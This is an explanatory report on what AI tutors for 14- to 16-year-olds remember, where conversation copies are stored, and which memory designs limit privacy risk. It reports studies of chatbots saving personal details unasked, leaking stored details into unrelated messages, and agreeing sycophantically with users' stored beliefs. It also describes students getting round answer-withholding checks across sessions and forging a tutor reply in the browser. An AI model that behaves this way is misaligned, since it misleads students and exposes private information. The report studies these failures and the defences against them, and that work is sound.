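# Conversational memory in AI tutors for students aged 14 to 16: privacy, retention and access

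## What an AI tutor remembers, and where the record is kept

An AI tutor is software that teaches by conversation. A student types a question or a half-finished answer, and a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, produces the reply. Two companies are usually involved. The tutor provider supplies the product to the school or the student, and it calls the model provider's language model for each reply. A few firms, including Google, play both roles.

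Many teenagers already study with AI. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds trials in schools, cites a National Literacy Trust report in which 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds were using AI to support their literacy and learning. That figure covers AI in general rather than tutoring products specifically.

A session is one continuous conversation between a student and the tutor, lasting until it is closed or times out. Every session involves some memory, because a tutor that forgot the conversation after each message would be useless. Whether any information should be kept after the session ends depends on where the product stores it.

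### Three places where memory can sit

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two opposite mistakes about chatbots. Some people believe that a chatbot keeps an ever-growing record and learns from every conversation, while others believe that it keeps nothing. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, traces both mistakes to people not distinguishing three kinds of memory: the model's weights, the text in the current prompt, and the data the product stores outside the model.

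A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. They hold a compressed and incomplete trace of the training data, and they stay fixed while people use the model, so a student who tells a tutor about a family illness doesn't change them. Her words could reach the weights only if a company separately decided to train a later model on stored chats. That would be hard to undo, because no one can find a sentence in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. Language models also sometimes reproduce snippets of their training text. OpenAI states that since March 2023 it has not trained its models on data sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call them, unless the customer opts in. The customer here is the tutor provider, and the student never sees the setting.

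The prompt is the text that the model receives for one reply. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", which means that nothing carries over from the previous request. The product makes the conversation seem continuous by sending the earlier messages again with each new one. *Keeping track of information*, a programming lesson from the University of Cambridge, shows a simple way to do this: the application keeps a list of messages, adds the user's latest to the end, and passes the whole list to the model. The conversation state is the text and settings that the tutor needs to give its next reply.

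Google's *Manage application history*, a guide for developers, gives three reasons for not resending a long conversation in full: the model has a maximum input size, the developer pays by the amount of text, and a very long history may draw the model's output away from the latest question. Developers therefore choose which parts of the conversation to include in each prompt. Forty minutes into a session, a student may notice that the tutor's replies no longer take account of something from the start. That text is no longer in the prompt, but it may well still be in the tutor provider's database.

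That database belongs to the last of Lin's three kinds, the product's own stores, and these are where Lin locates many of the privacy and governance risks. They can include:

- the transcript, which is the stored word-for-word record of a session;
- a learner profile, which is a structured record of what a student knows or struggles with, kept apart from the transcript;
- a search index, which lets software find old passages by their meaning and paste them into a new prompt.

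Persistent memory is anything the product stores from one session and feeds into a later one. A stored transcript that never returns to a prompt is not persistent memory, but somebody could still read it, leak it or hand it over. If a seller says a tutor "has no memory", the buyer should find out whether that means no persistent memory or no stored transcripts. Lin advises asking where the product stores information, how it reuses it and under what policy, instead of asking whether the model remembers a person.

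### The path of one message

The worked examples from here on use an invented school with 1,000 students aged 14 to 16, each of whom uses the tutor three times a week. That makes 3,000 sessions a week, or 114,000 over a 38-week school year.

One evening, a 15-year-old at this school types to the AI tutor, "I still don't get factorising, and my mum is ill." If nobody has made a special effort to limit copying, an ordinary tutor will make the copies of this message described below. Products differ, and a careful provider can avoid several of these copies.

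The browser handles the student's message first. It shows the message on the screen and may also save the conversation on the device so that the page can recover from a dropped connection. On a shared family computer, the next person to use it could find the saved conversation. The browser sends the message to the tutor provider with a cookie or login token that identifies the student's account.

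The tutor provider's server saves the student's message in the transcript, with an account number and the time. A second copy may be saved in the server's diagnostic logs, which programmers use to trace faults and which often include the content of failed requests. The software then assembles a prompt from the tutor's standing instructions, the earlier messages, any learner profile and the new message, and sends it to the model provider.

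Producing a reply doesn't change the model's weights, but the model provider may still keep the text. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API. These may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Some features also store what OpenAI calls "application state", which is data the feature needs to finish its task. Other model providers set their own terms. If the student's sentence is the first of ten messages in the session, and the product resends the whole conversation each time, the model provider receives the sentence ten times, and a log of complete prompts will contain ten copies of it.

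A safety filter is a separate program that scores text for signs of danger. In Lin's model of a deployed system, filters can check the prompt before the language model receives it and the reply after the model produces it. The tutor provider may run the filter itself or send the text to another company, which then holds a copy too. "My mum is ill" may or may not trigger an alert to the safeguarding lead, the member of school staff responsible for acting on concerns about a child's safety. An alert is a new record containing the sentence, the student's name and a risk score.

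The tutor's replies can also reveal what a student has disclosed. If a student mentions their mother's illness while asking for help with factorising, the tutor will probably express sympathy before turning to the maths. A provider that deleted the student's message but kept the reply would then still have a record of the illness.

The next morning, a teacher opens the dashboard, which shows how the class is getting on. Government buyers want this feature. In *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, a press release of April 2026, UK ministers asked for tools that show teachers how children are progressing and where they may be struggling. A narrow dashboard would list factorising as a topic for more practice, but one that displays a machine-written summary of each session might also mention the student's mother. If the product has persistent memory, the software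 may also save a note for next time, and that note might mention her too.

The tutor provider copies its database to separate storage overnight in case of a failure. If a student deletes a conversation the next day, it is removed from the live database but stays in the backup until a newer backup overwrites it.

So one sentence can end up in nine places: the student's device, the transcript, the diagnostic log, two stores at the model provider, the filter's records, the dashboard, the memory note and the backup. A maths teacher can use the first half of the sentence for weeks, but the second half is health information about a woman who has never opened the tutor and does not know that it holds anything about her.

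### Who answers for the copies, and who can join them up

European and British law divides responsibility for these copies between two roles. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Where a school chooses a tutor for its own teaching, the school is normally the controller and the tutor provider its processor, with the model provider as a further processor under the tutor provider. The roles depend on what each body does, so a tutor provider that uses transcripts for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Before high-risk processing begins, the controller must analyse the risks in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It must also set a retention period for each record, after which the record must be deleted. US federal law is instead based on the education record, which is a record directly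 related to a student and maintained by the school or by someone acting for it.

How much the copies reveal depends heavily on whether anyone can connect them. Two sessions are linkable if someone holding the data can tell that they came from the same student. A persistent identifier, such as an account, cookie or device code, lets a service recognise the same student again. Sessions can still be linked when names are replaced with codes. Data in that form is pseudonymised, because someone still holds the key that turns the codes back into names. Even without the key, a person can see that student 4471 was online on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday.

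At the invented school, a year of linkable data is 114 sessions per student. One session shows that a student's mother was ill one evening, but all 114 together could show when the illness began, which weeks the student stopped doing homework, how late at night she was working and whether her marks recovered. Without links between sessions, the school's record would be 114,000 separate conversations. Some would still contain clues to who wrote them, but it would be much harder to piece together any one student's life.

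### Why ages 14 to 16 are a distinct case

Much of the law on children's data depends on the child's age. The US federal law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, so it doesn't apply to students aged 14 to 16. In Europe, the age at which young people can consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent ranges from 13 to 16 depending on the country, so some of these students still need a parent's consent.

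Students' consent may not matter, because the school often decides whether they use the tutor. A 15-year-old who dislikes a photo app's terms can delete the app, but if her maths department sets homework through a tutor, she can't refuse the tutor without also refusing the homework.

Under Google's plans for 2027, school administrators will decide for all their students whether to turn on its AI tools. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, announced that Google was bringing Guided Learning, its tutoring mode, to Google Search and Google Classroom, and changing the controls it gives to schools. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, reported that Google will turn off the AI tools in its software for school students unless an administrator turns them on. However, a school that restricts the tools will also lose access to Google Search,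 and its students will see a message from the school saying that Search is unavailable, which puts pressure on administrators to allow the tools.

### England's AI tutoring programme

The largest current attempt to give this age group AI tutors is in England. In January 2026, UK ministers promised tools designed with teachers and available to schools by the end of 2027 (*450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). They argued that this would be fairer, because one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning by around five months and richer families are much more likely to buy it.

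In January, the figure of 450,000 referred to children on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, roughly ages 13 to 16. By April the UK government had narrowed the programme to Years 9 and 10, ages 13 to 15, but kept the same figure. It is best read as a rough ceiling on how many disadvantaged pupils the tools might reach in a year, rather than a count of users.

Eight suppliers won contracts worth £2.88 million in total in June, according to Kenney (2026) in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (DfE is the Department for Education). The suppliers were Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity Tech. Pearson is working in partnership with Anthropic, a model company, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). Kenney reported that human tutors worried the tools would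 lack human oversight and that pupils might disclose safeguarding concerns to software.

Google was no longer part of the programme within weeks. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that a modified contract notice listed PA Consulting in its place. The government would not discuss the negotiations, but said that it does not offer one supplier better terms than the rest and moves to the next when it cannot agree terms. Google gave no explanation. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, later dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been running the programme jointly with the Department for Education, and it was unclear who would take over its share.

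The programme is still at the research stage. Under DSIT's contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the eight contracts pay for research and development but not for the supply of tutoring tools, which the government would have to buy separately. The aim is still to make the tools available nationally in 2027. Kenney found little detail on what they will look like, including whether they will be chatbots and how closely teachers will have to supervise them. DfE has since paid for some of the checking through a contract for school AI benchmarks, which Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reported in August. Independent evidence on learning will take longer, as EEF plans three separate trials of AI study tools with Year 9 and Year 10 pupils for the spring and summer of 2027.

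The UK government has publicly promised that nobody will publish identifiable pupil data, and that nobody will train AI models on pupils' work without parental permission. Neither promise limits how long a supplier may keep a transcript, or who may read it. *AI Classroom Tutors*, the programme's web page, describes early work on the data that would give AI tools "a rounded understanding of a pupil's journey", and on ways to stop the tools' output from being locked inside one supplier's product. Such a record would be a form of persistent memory that could be passed from one AI tutor to the next.

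## Deciding whether the tutor needs to remember past sessions

An AI tutor can forget everything when a session closes, keep the full text of every conversation, or do something in between. Keeping more gives the tutor more information to use, but it also means the provider holds more information about the student. There is much less evidence that memory helps students learn than that it causes problems.

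### Four options, from least data to most

The most private option is to keep nothing after the session. The tutor still has the conversation while the student is working, so it can explain a method, ask questions and return to a mistake she made ten minutes ago. But on Thursday it has no record of Monday's session, so the student has to say what she was stuck on, or her teacher has to set the topic. The tutor provider has no record of the session for anyone to read or leak, although the model provider may keep its own logs for a while.

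A provider that wants some continuity can keep only a learner profile, which stores the estimated probability that the student has mastered each skill in the course and the date she last practised it. The tutor can then choose a question of suitable difficulty or return to a topic she hasn't practised for a month. The profile reveals how well she is doing at school, which is sensitive information about a 15-year-old, but if it has no free-text field, it can't record that her mother is ill. If the invented school's maths course has 60 skills, the profiles of all 1,000 students would contain 60,000 estimates and no text written by students.

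Summaries of past chats hold more information. After each session the language model writes a short note, and the software adds the notes to later prompts. This suits work that continues across sessions, such as an essay, because the tutor can pick up the argument where the student left it. It can also reuse an explanation that worked last time. The notes contain whatever the model happened to include, which could be the essay plan but could equally be the mother's illness or a remark that the student lacks confidence.

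The last option is to keep full transcripts and let the model search them. The tutor could show a student her working from October and ask what she would change. By the end of the year, the system would hold transcripts of all 114 of her sessions, including remarks that nobody thought important at the time.

### What memory could add to teaching

Human tutors remember their students between lessons, and a student who had to explain herself again every time would soon lose patience. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry information from one task to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that this persistence lets a system avoid repeating work, suit its behaviour to a particular user and adapt without retraining. For a tutor, memory is probably most valuable for revision, because students forget, and a tutor can't judge when to return to an old topic without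 knowing when the student last practised it.

Developers of research tutors have tried to measure the benefit of memory by removing it and scoring the tutor again. In *DeepTutor* (2026), this mainly lowered the scores for personalisation and for how well the practice suited the learner's level. *RegulaTutor* (2026) reports that removing the component that interprets evidence about the learner lowered the teaching score from 3.340 to 3.176, about 5%.

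*Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) contains the most useful of these tests for choosing between the four options. It describes a maths tutor and tests it on logged answers from an online learning platform. Removing the tutor's memory of past interactions lowered its performance by 4.9% on average. Removing its "persona", a compact description of the student, lowered it by 11.5%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a short profile helps teaching more than a record of each session.

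All of these are benchmark scores, and none shows that a real student learned more. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed the research on tutors built on large language models and concluded that these tutors can improve learning, depending on how they teach, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure the result. They found much less evidence on whether adapting teaching to the individual learner works, and on whether any gains last.

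No known trial has compared learning between students given a tutor with memory and students given the same tutor without it. Current trials tend to test other things. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), for example, is a preregistered experiment in which 400 adults practised setting up equations and received one of four types of feedback, ranging from the correct answer alone to a guided conversation about each error. The experiment took place in a single session, so it did not test memory between sessions. If a seller claims that memory raises attainment, a school should ask for trial evidence.

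### How a learner profile turns answers into an estimate

Learner profiles are usually updated by knowledge tracing. The software starts with an estimate of how likely it is that the student has mastered a skill, and revises it after every right or wrong answer. It has to allow for students who know the skill but sometimes slip up, and for those who don't know it but sometimes guess correctly.

Suppose the profile gives a student a 40% chance of having mastered factorising. Suppose also that students who have mastered it answer correctly 90% of the time, and those who haven't do so 20% of the time. (These figures are invented; a developer would estimate them from past answers.) Out of 100 students with this profile, 36 of the 40 who have mastered factorising will get the next question right, and so will 12 of the other 60. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from students who have mastered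 the topic, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 75%. If the student then gets a question wrong, the same reasoning lowers it to 27%.

In symbols, with p for the old estimate, s for the chance of a slip and g for the chance of a lucky guess, the new estimate is:

- after a right answer, p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g];
- after a wrong answer, ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

Many versions then add a small allowance for what the student learned from the question. An allowance of 10% of the remaining 25% would raise the 75% to 77.5%.

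After this calculation, the software can discard the question, the answer and the student's working. It needs to keep only the new estimate and the date, so a learner profile can be much smaller than a transcript.

The estimate of a student's skills depends on marking their answers correctly. Older tutoring programs drew on a fixed bank of questions with known answers. In an open conversation, the language model has to mark a reply such as "oh, so it's the minus one" as right or wrong and match it to a skill. If it does either incorrectly, the tutor stores the error in the student's profile as fact.

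Estimates also become outdated. Ding and colleagues point out that old memories can override newer evidence because nothing marks them as out of date. A student who struggled in October and had help over Christmas might still be getting easy questions in March. The date beside each estimate lets the software give old results less weight, and a provider should be able to explain how its product does this.

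A tutor may not need the learner profile for a single topic. Two correct answers in a row would take the student in the example from 40% to 75% and then to 93%, so a tutor that remembers nothing could recover most of the profile's information about factorising by asking two quick questions at the start of a session. Checking all 60 skills this way would take 120 questions, which is too many for any student. The profile is most useful when the tutor has to choose what the student practises, and adds little when she or her teacher has already chosen.

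### Students who collect an answer across sessions

Apart from personalisation, memory may also help prevent the tutor from giving away homework answers. Tutor providers commonly instruct the model not to give these answers, and some add a program that checks each reply before the student sees it. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) showed that students can get around these checks by spreading their requests over several sessions. A student can ask for one step of the solution per session, try again in a new session after a refusal, or ask for a full worked solution to a "practice" problem that is really her homework with different numbers.

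Their defence is a ledger that records, for each student, how much of each problem the tutor has already given away. When a student brings a problem, the software solves it and breaks the solution into steps. In one test problem, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, and the fare is 7 cents per km. The solution has four steps: two multiplications to get the distances (162 km and 82 km), an addition to get the total (244 km) and a final multiplication to get the fare (1,708 cents).

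Before the tutor sends a reply, a program called a gate works out which steps the student could complete after reading it. She can complete a step if the tutor has told her its result, or if the tutor has shown her the method and she can already work out the numbers it needs. The gate blocks the reply if she could then reach the final answer, or if she could complete more than a set share of the steps, not counting those she has already done correctly herself. If the limit is half, the tutor could give her the first distance on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but the gate would block the total distance on Thursday and she would get a guiding question instead.

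A worked solution to the renumbered problem contains none of the original values, so a check for the answer 1,708 would let it through. The gate catches it by comparing the sequence of operations and ignoring the numbers. After each refusal, the gate also loosens its criteria for a match, because a student who keeps trying is likely to find a version the software doesn't recognise.

Muttineni and colleagues first tested the ledger in a simulation with 3,000 generated problems of four to eight steps. The simulated cheats had twelve sessions each and already knew about a third of the skills. The ledger cut the success rate of asking for renumbered versions from 100% to 10.6%. Without the looser matching after refusals, 27.1% of these attempts still succeeded. The success rate of requests for one step at a time fell less, from 33.8% to 24.6%. Simulated honest students were no worse off with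 the ledger. The stronger ones succeeded on 99.5% of problems and the weaker ones on 94%. Lowering the limit from a half to a quarter stopped more of the step-by-step requests, but the weaker honest students then finished only 85.9% of their problems.

The researchers then tried 60 four-step problems with two real language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The table shows the percentage of attempts that yielded the answer with the ledger and with a gate that resets each session.

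| | Qwen: no gate | Qwen: session gate | Qwen: ledger | Phi: no gate | Phi: session gate | Phi: ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the "answer key" | 67 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| One step per session | 43 | 6 | 6 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Renumbered problem | 58 | 58 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Honest students who finished | 99 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

A gate with no memory between sessions did as well as the ledger on everything except renumbered problems. The ledger still failed on some of these, mostly because the program that identifies each problem's structure missed 18% of the renumbered versions. When each small model had to identify the structure itself, leaks rose to 20% and 43%.

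These are early results. Both models are much smaller than those in commercial tutors, and the problems were arithmetic puzzles built from six templates. No students took part, because the researchers scripted both the cheating and the honest behaviour. A student could evade the ledger completely by using a second account.

The tests also didn't measure what students would lose if the tutor stopped showing them worked examples. Working through a similar problem with different numbers is an ordinary way to teach, and many honest students ask for it. The scripted honest students asked only for hints and, when those failed, for help with a single step, so the 98% completion rate doesn't reflect that loss.

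The ledger adds fairly little privacy risk. It stores solution steps, values and codes rather than anything the student wrote, and the design does not require stored transcripts. But it needs a persistent identifier to connect Monday's session with Thursday's, and it keeps a count of refusals, which a teacher could easily read as a count of attempts to cheat. A provider could limit both problems by deleting each entry once the homework is due.

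### What happens when a chatbot saves and reuses personal details

Research on general-purpose chatbots gives some idea of what a tutor might store if it kept summaries or searchable transcripts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories in data donated by 80 adult users. For 96% of the memories, the message that led to the memory contained no request to remember anything. Of all the memories, 28% contained personal data as defined by European law, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions.

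The 96% figure comes from a search for words such as "remember" and "save", which may have missed some requests. OpenAI's policy also allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, though the company says it trains the system not to save sensitive ones unprompted. Most of the memories were accurate, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. Better accuracy would therefore not solve the problem, since an accurate note about a 15-year-old's fear of failure still records something sensitive about her.

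A larger audit produced almost the same figure. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 7,051 ChatGPT memories from 766 adults in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that 95% were saved without a detected command from the user. ChatGPT had also recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits. A message about a cough could become a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A tutor could similarly store "my mum is ill" as a lasting fact about a student's family and still include it in her prompts long after her mother had recovered. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT builds its memory, so these results describe an earlier version.

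Memory can also change what people later reveal. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, created 300 simulated users from US census records, each with 24 personal attributes such as age, income and household size. Each simulated user held 80 conversations with an AI assistant, which would take students at the invented school about 27 weeks. The software wrote and kept summaries of the conversations in both conditions, but the assistant received summaries of earlier conversations in only one. Any difference in what the two sets of summaries revealed therefore came from what the users had said.

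The assistants gave better replies with memory, but the records also revealed more about the users by the later sessions. With memory, the simulated users stated or confirmed an attribute in 18.5% of their turns after the opening one, compared with 12.1% without it. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, the rates were almost equal. The difference arose because the assistant brought up details from earlier conversations, the user confirmed them, and the next summary recorded the confirmation. A student whose tutor asks how her mother is doing may well find the question kind, but she will probably answer it, and her answer will go into the next summary.

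Refusing to answer gave the simulated users little protection. They refused more often when the true answer was sensitive, such as having no health insurance, and after a refusal the model's next guess moved towards the sensitive answer. A small pilot with eight real people compared memory on with memory off. The model inferred more new information about every one of them with memory on, but the pilot did not measure what they learned.

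### When details turn up in the wrong place

A detail that was harmless in one conversation can cause trouble in another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the stored memories of ten invented adults, with about 147 personal details each, and asked them to write messages to people such as doctors, landlords and employers. Each message required some of the details but made others clearly inappropriate. The share of details that a model revealed inappropriately ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o did better partly because it also left out necessary details, including only 44% of those the messages needed.

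These figures describe the worst case. A detail counts as leaked if it appears once in any unsuitable message, over five attempts at each. A detail with a 5% chance of leaking on each attempt would leak at least once in five attempts 23% of the time. The risk therefore grows with use. For GPT-5, the rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. A tutor mostly writes to the student, so the closest parallel is a progress note it writes for a teacher or parent.

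*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at replies to the user instead, testing 18 models on 500 synthetic cases. In 200 of these cases, the stored memories were irrelevant to the question, yet they distorted the median model's answer 53% of the time. The rate was highest, at 61%, when the memories were about education and the question was about health. A student who asked about her headaches might be told about exam stress because the tutor had a note about her mock results.

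Another 200 cases tested sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 59% of cases. This should worry teachers more than the leaks, because much of a tutor's job is telling students that they are wrong. The cases covered beliefs about topics such as work, identity and politics, so it is still unclear whether a note like "confident with algebra" would make a tutor go easier on algebra mistakes.

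PersistBench also overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. But when they replaced the memories with ones from unrelated cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former level, which suggests that the stored details caused most of it.

Removing sensitive remarks before storing anything can fail to avoid these problems, because a model could still infer a secret by combining details from separate sessions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, using 288 synthetic cases in which no single session gives the secret away. One session might mention the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third might include a directory entry showing that the code belongs to a counselling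 programme. The researchers then set an everyday task that didn't require the secret and checked whether the model stated it anyway.

The model never needlessly disclosed the secret when it had no history. It did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with six memory systems that stored notes, summaries or extracted facts, and in 22.9% of cases with every past session in the prompt. The full text did not clearly help the model, which completed 18.1% of the tasks with it and 13.5% to 20.1% with the memory systems. A tutor that searched its transcripts and retrieved only a few passages would probably disclose less than one that received all of them. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that summaries are safer than transcripts but still not safe.

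The evidence on memory's harms comes from a mixture of real chats and simulations:

| Work | Systems tested | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | ChatGPT | 80 adults, real chats |
| Zaman and Hoque | ChatGPT | 766 adults, real chats |
| Kaneko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4-Flash | 300 simulated users, plus a pilot with eight people |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 32B, Mistral 7B | 10 invented adults |
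| Pulipaka and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | 500 synthetic cases |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B in the main test | 288 synthetic cases |

None of these studies looked at 14- to 16-year-olds or tested a tutoring product. Developers have released newer models since most of these tests, and those may handle memories better. The rates could be higher or lower for teenagers doing homework, but the problems arise in the same way whatever the user's age.

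### Whether better-organised memory reduces the harm

Many assistants give the model its memories as one long list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried sorting the list under headings such as health, education and family, without removing anything. They tested seven models on PersistBench. The best version, which let the software add new headings as needed, reduced leakage between subjects by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories. Sycophancy stayed at around 95%.

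Stricter selection reduces leakage further, but models then fail far more of the questions that need a memory. When Hannoon and colleagues passed on only the memories that closely matched the question, leakage fell to 24.4%, while the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their strictest setting eliminated leakage between subjects, but the models failed 97% of the questions for which memory was useful.

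A plain instruction may work better for a tutor. Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user brought them up. In the two models where they tried this, the assistant revealed about as little personal information as it did without memory, and most of the improvement in its replies remained. Mireshghallah and colleagues had less success with cautious instructions, which made GPT-5 leave out necessary details along with the private ones. But their tasks often required some personal information. A tutor can explain factorising without any, so telling it to avoid personal matters would harm its replies much less.

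A learner profile made up only of skill estimates takes separation further, because details about health and family never enter the store. None of these benchmarks tested such a profile, and it could still do harm, for example if a low estimate led the tutor to expect too little of a student. But the failures these researchers measured all depended on personal details or opinions reaching the prompt, and the profile contains neither.

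### A rule for choosing

The tutor should store nothing by default, and any memory added should be limited to what a specific teaching task requires. The person proposing the memory should have to name that task. "Personalisation" is too vague to count, because it could justify storing almost any data.

- If the student or teacher chooses the topic each time, keep nothing after the session. A couple of questions at the start will show the tutor where to begin.
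- If the tutor has to choose what a student practises over weeks or months, keep a learner profile with a fixed list of skills, a date for each estimate and no free text. A school that is worried about answer-collecting can add a ledger for current homework.
- If a piece of work runs over several sessions, keep a summary of that work alone. The student should decide whether to save it, and be able to read and correct it. The provider should delete it when she hands the work in.
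- Don't give the model searchable transcripts of past sessions unless a trial shows that students learn more with them than with a profile or a summary.

A school in England also has to check its choice against the national rule on what a tutor may remember. At the invented school, the maths department would probably choose a learner profile, because it wants the tutor to schedule revision across the whole course. The English department might allow only summaries for coursework. Neither department would need the product's automatic memory, and both should ask the provider to switch it off before the first student logs in.

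## Keeping a conversation going without tracking the student

A department that wants no memory between sessions still needs the tutor to follow one conversation for forty minutes. The tutor can do this without a persistent identifier, because the model needs only the text of the conversation, without a name or account number. Making two sessions unlinkable is harder, because every component that handles the text, from the browser to the model provider, has to keep them separate. A single cookie left over from an earlier session is enough to link them.

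### Resending the text, and what it costs

The product resends the conversation with every message, so the model provider could erase everything after each reply and the next request would still contain all the text the model needs.

The resent text adds up quickly. Providers measure text in tokens, which are short chunks averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a session has 25 turns, each made up of a 150-token question and a 250-token reply, and the tutor's instructions take 800 tokens. The finished transcript is 25 × 400 = 10,000 tokens long. The first request contains 950 tokens, and each later one is 400 tokens longer than the one before. The length of request number n is:

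800 + 150n + 250(n − 1) = 550 + 400n

Adding up all 25 requests gives:

25 × 550 + 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 13,750 + 130,000 = 143,750

Over a session of 25 turns, the product therefore sends more than 14 times as many tokens as the transcript contains. Over 50 turns, it would send 537,500 tokens, nearly four times as many as over 25. At the invented school, it would send about 431 million tokens a week across 3,000 sessions of 25 turns.

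Developers still pay for earlier text when the model provider stores the conversation. OpenAI lets them send the identifier of the previous response instead of resending the earlier text, but it still bills all the earlier text in the chain as input. Model providers reduce the cost of repeated text by caching the results of processing the start of a prompt, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Google says that continuing from a stored conversation makes its cache easier to use, so storing conversations with Google may save some money.

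A tutor provider can also send less text by including only the last eight exchanges with each new question. This would cut the total by 38%, to 89,350 tokens. The tutor would then reply without access to the start of the session, which matters more for an essay than for a set of short algebra questions.

### Text held in the browser tab

The simplest way to avoid storing the conversation on a server is to keep it in the open web page. When the student sends a message, the page sends the whole conversation so far to the tutor provider's server. The server adds the tutor's instructions, calls the model, returns the reply and deletes its copy.

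The page can't safely call the model provider directly, because it would have to contain the tutor provider's secret access key, which any student could copy. Some model providers also block such calls. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers with a zero-retention agreement can't call the company's API from a browser. The student's words therefore pass through the tutor provider's server, and the design fails if someone there turns on logging of complete requests.

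Nothing in this design connects two sessions. The tutor provider could link them only through other data it receives, such as the student's network address.

A student with some technical skill can edit the conversation in her browser before the page sends it. She could insert a reply in which the tutor agrees to give full answers, and the model would treat it as real. The server can prevent this by attaching a digital signature to each reply and checking the signatures when the conversation comes back.

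### A session code that expires

Alternatively, the server can hold the conversation for a short time. When the session starts, it generates a long random code, stores the text under that code and gives the code to the page. The page then sends only the code and the new text with each message. After an hour without a message, the server deletes the conversation, and the next session gets an unrelated code.

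Anthropic offers its customers a feature called message threads, which holds a conversation encrypted in memory, without writing it to durable storage, and deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI's Conversations feature instead gives each conversation a "durable identifier" that works across sessions and devices, and the usual 30-day limit on stored responses doesn't apply.

If the code changes with each session, the tutor provider can follow the student within a session but can't link that session to the next. A code stored in a cookie that the product renews at every visit becomes a persistent identifier. A log that records the code beside an account number also lets the provider link sessions.

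### An encrypted bundle on the student's device

Here the server encrypts the conversation with a key that only the tutor provider holds, sends the encrypted bundle to the student's browser and deletes its own copy. The browser returns the bundle with her next message. The server decrypts it, adds the new exchange and sends back a new bundle. OpenAI does something similar with its models' reasoning, which it returns as encrypted items that the customer's software sends back with the next request.

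A suitable form of encryption lets the server detect any change the student makes to the history. The tutor provider can also make old bundles unreadable without finding every copy, by using a new key each week and destroying the old one. This works even on copies that the student's device has backed up.

A bundle could carry a learner profile from one session to the next without the tutor provider storing it. However, Monday's results would then arrive with Thursday's first message, so the server can link the two sessions at that moment. Whether anyone can link them later depends on what the server logs. Starting every session without a bundle avoids this link.

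Students can also restore an old bundle. Muttineni and colleagues proposed a ledger that counts the steps of a homework solution that the tutor has already given away. This ledger would not work if it were carried in the bundle, because a student could save Monday's bundle and restore it on Thursday, and the ledger would have no record of the steps given away on Tuesday.

### A school gateway

A gateway is a server between the students and the tutor provider. The school runs it or pays a company to run it. The student signs in to the gateway with her school account. The gateway creates a code for the session, records the code and her name in a table, and forwards her messages with only the code attached. The messages reach the tutor provider from the gateway's network address, so the provider doesn't see her home network address.

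The school can link all of a student's sessions because it has the table, but the tutor provider can't if the gateway creates a new code for each session. If the gateway instead gives each student one code for the whole year, the tutor provider holds pseudonymised data, with 114 sessions under each code.

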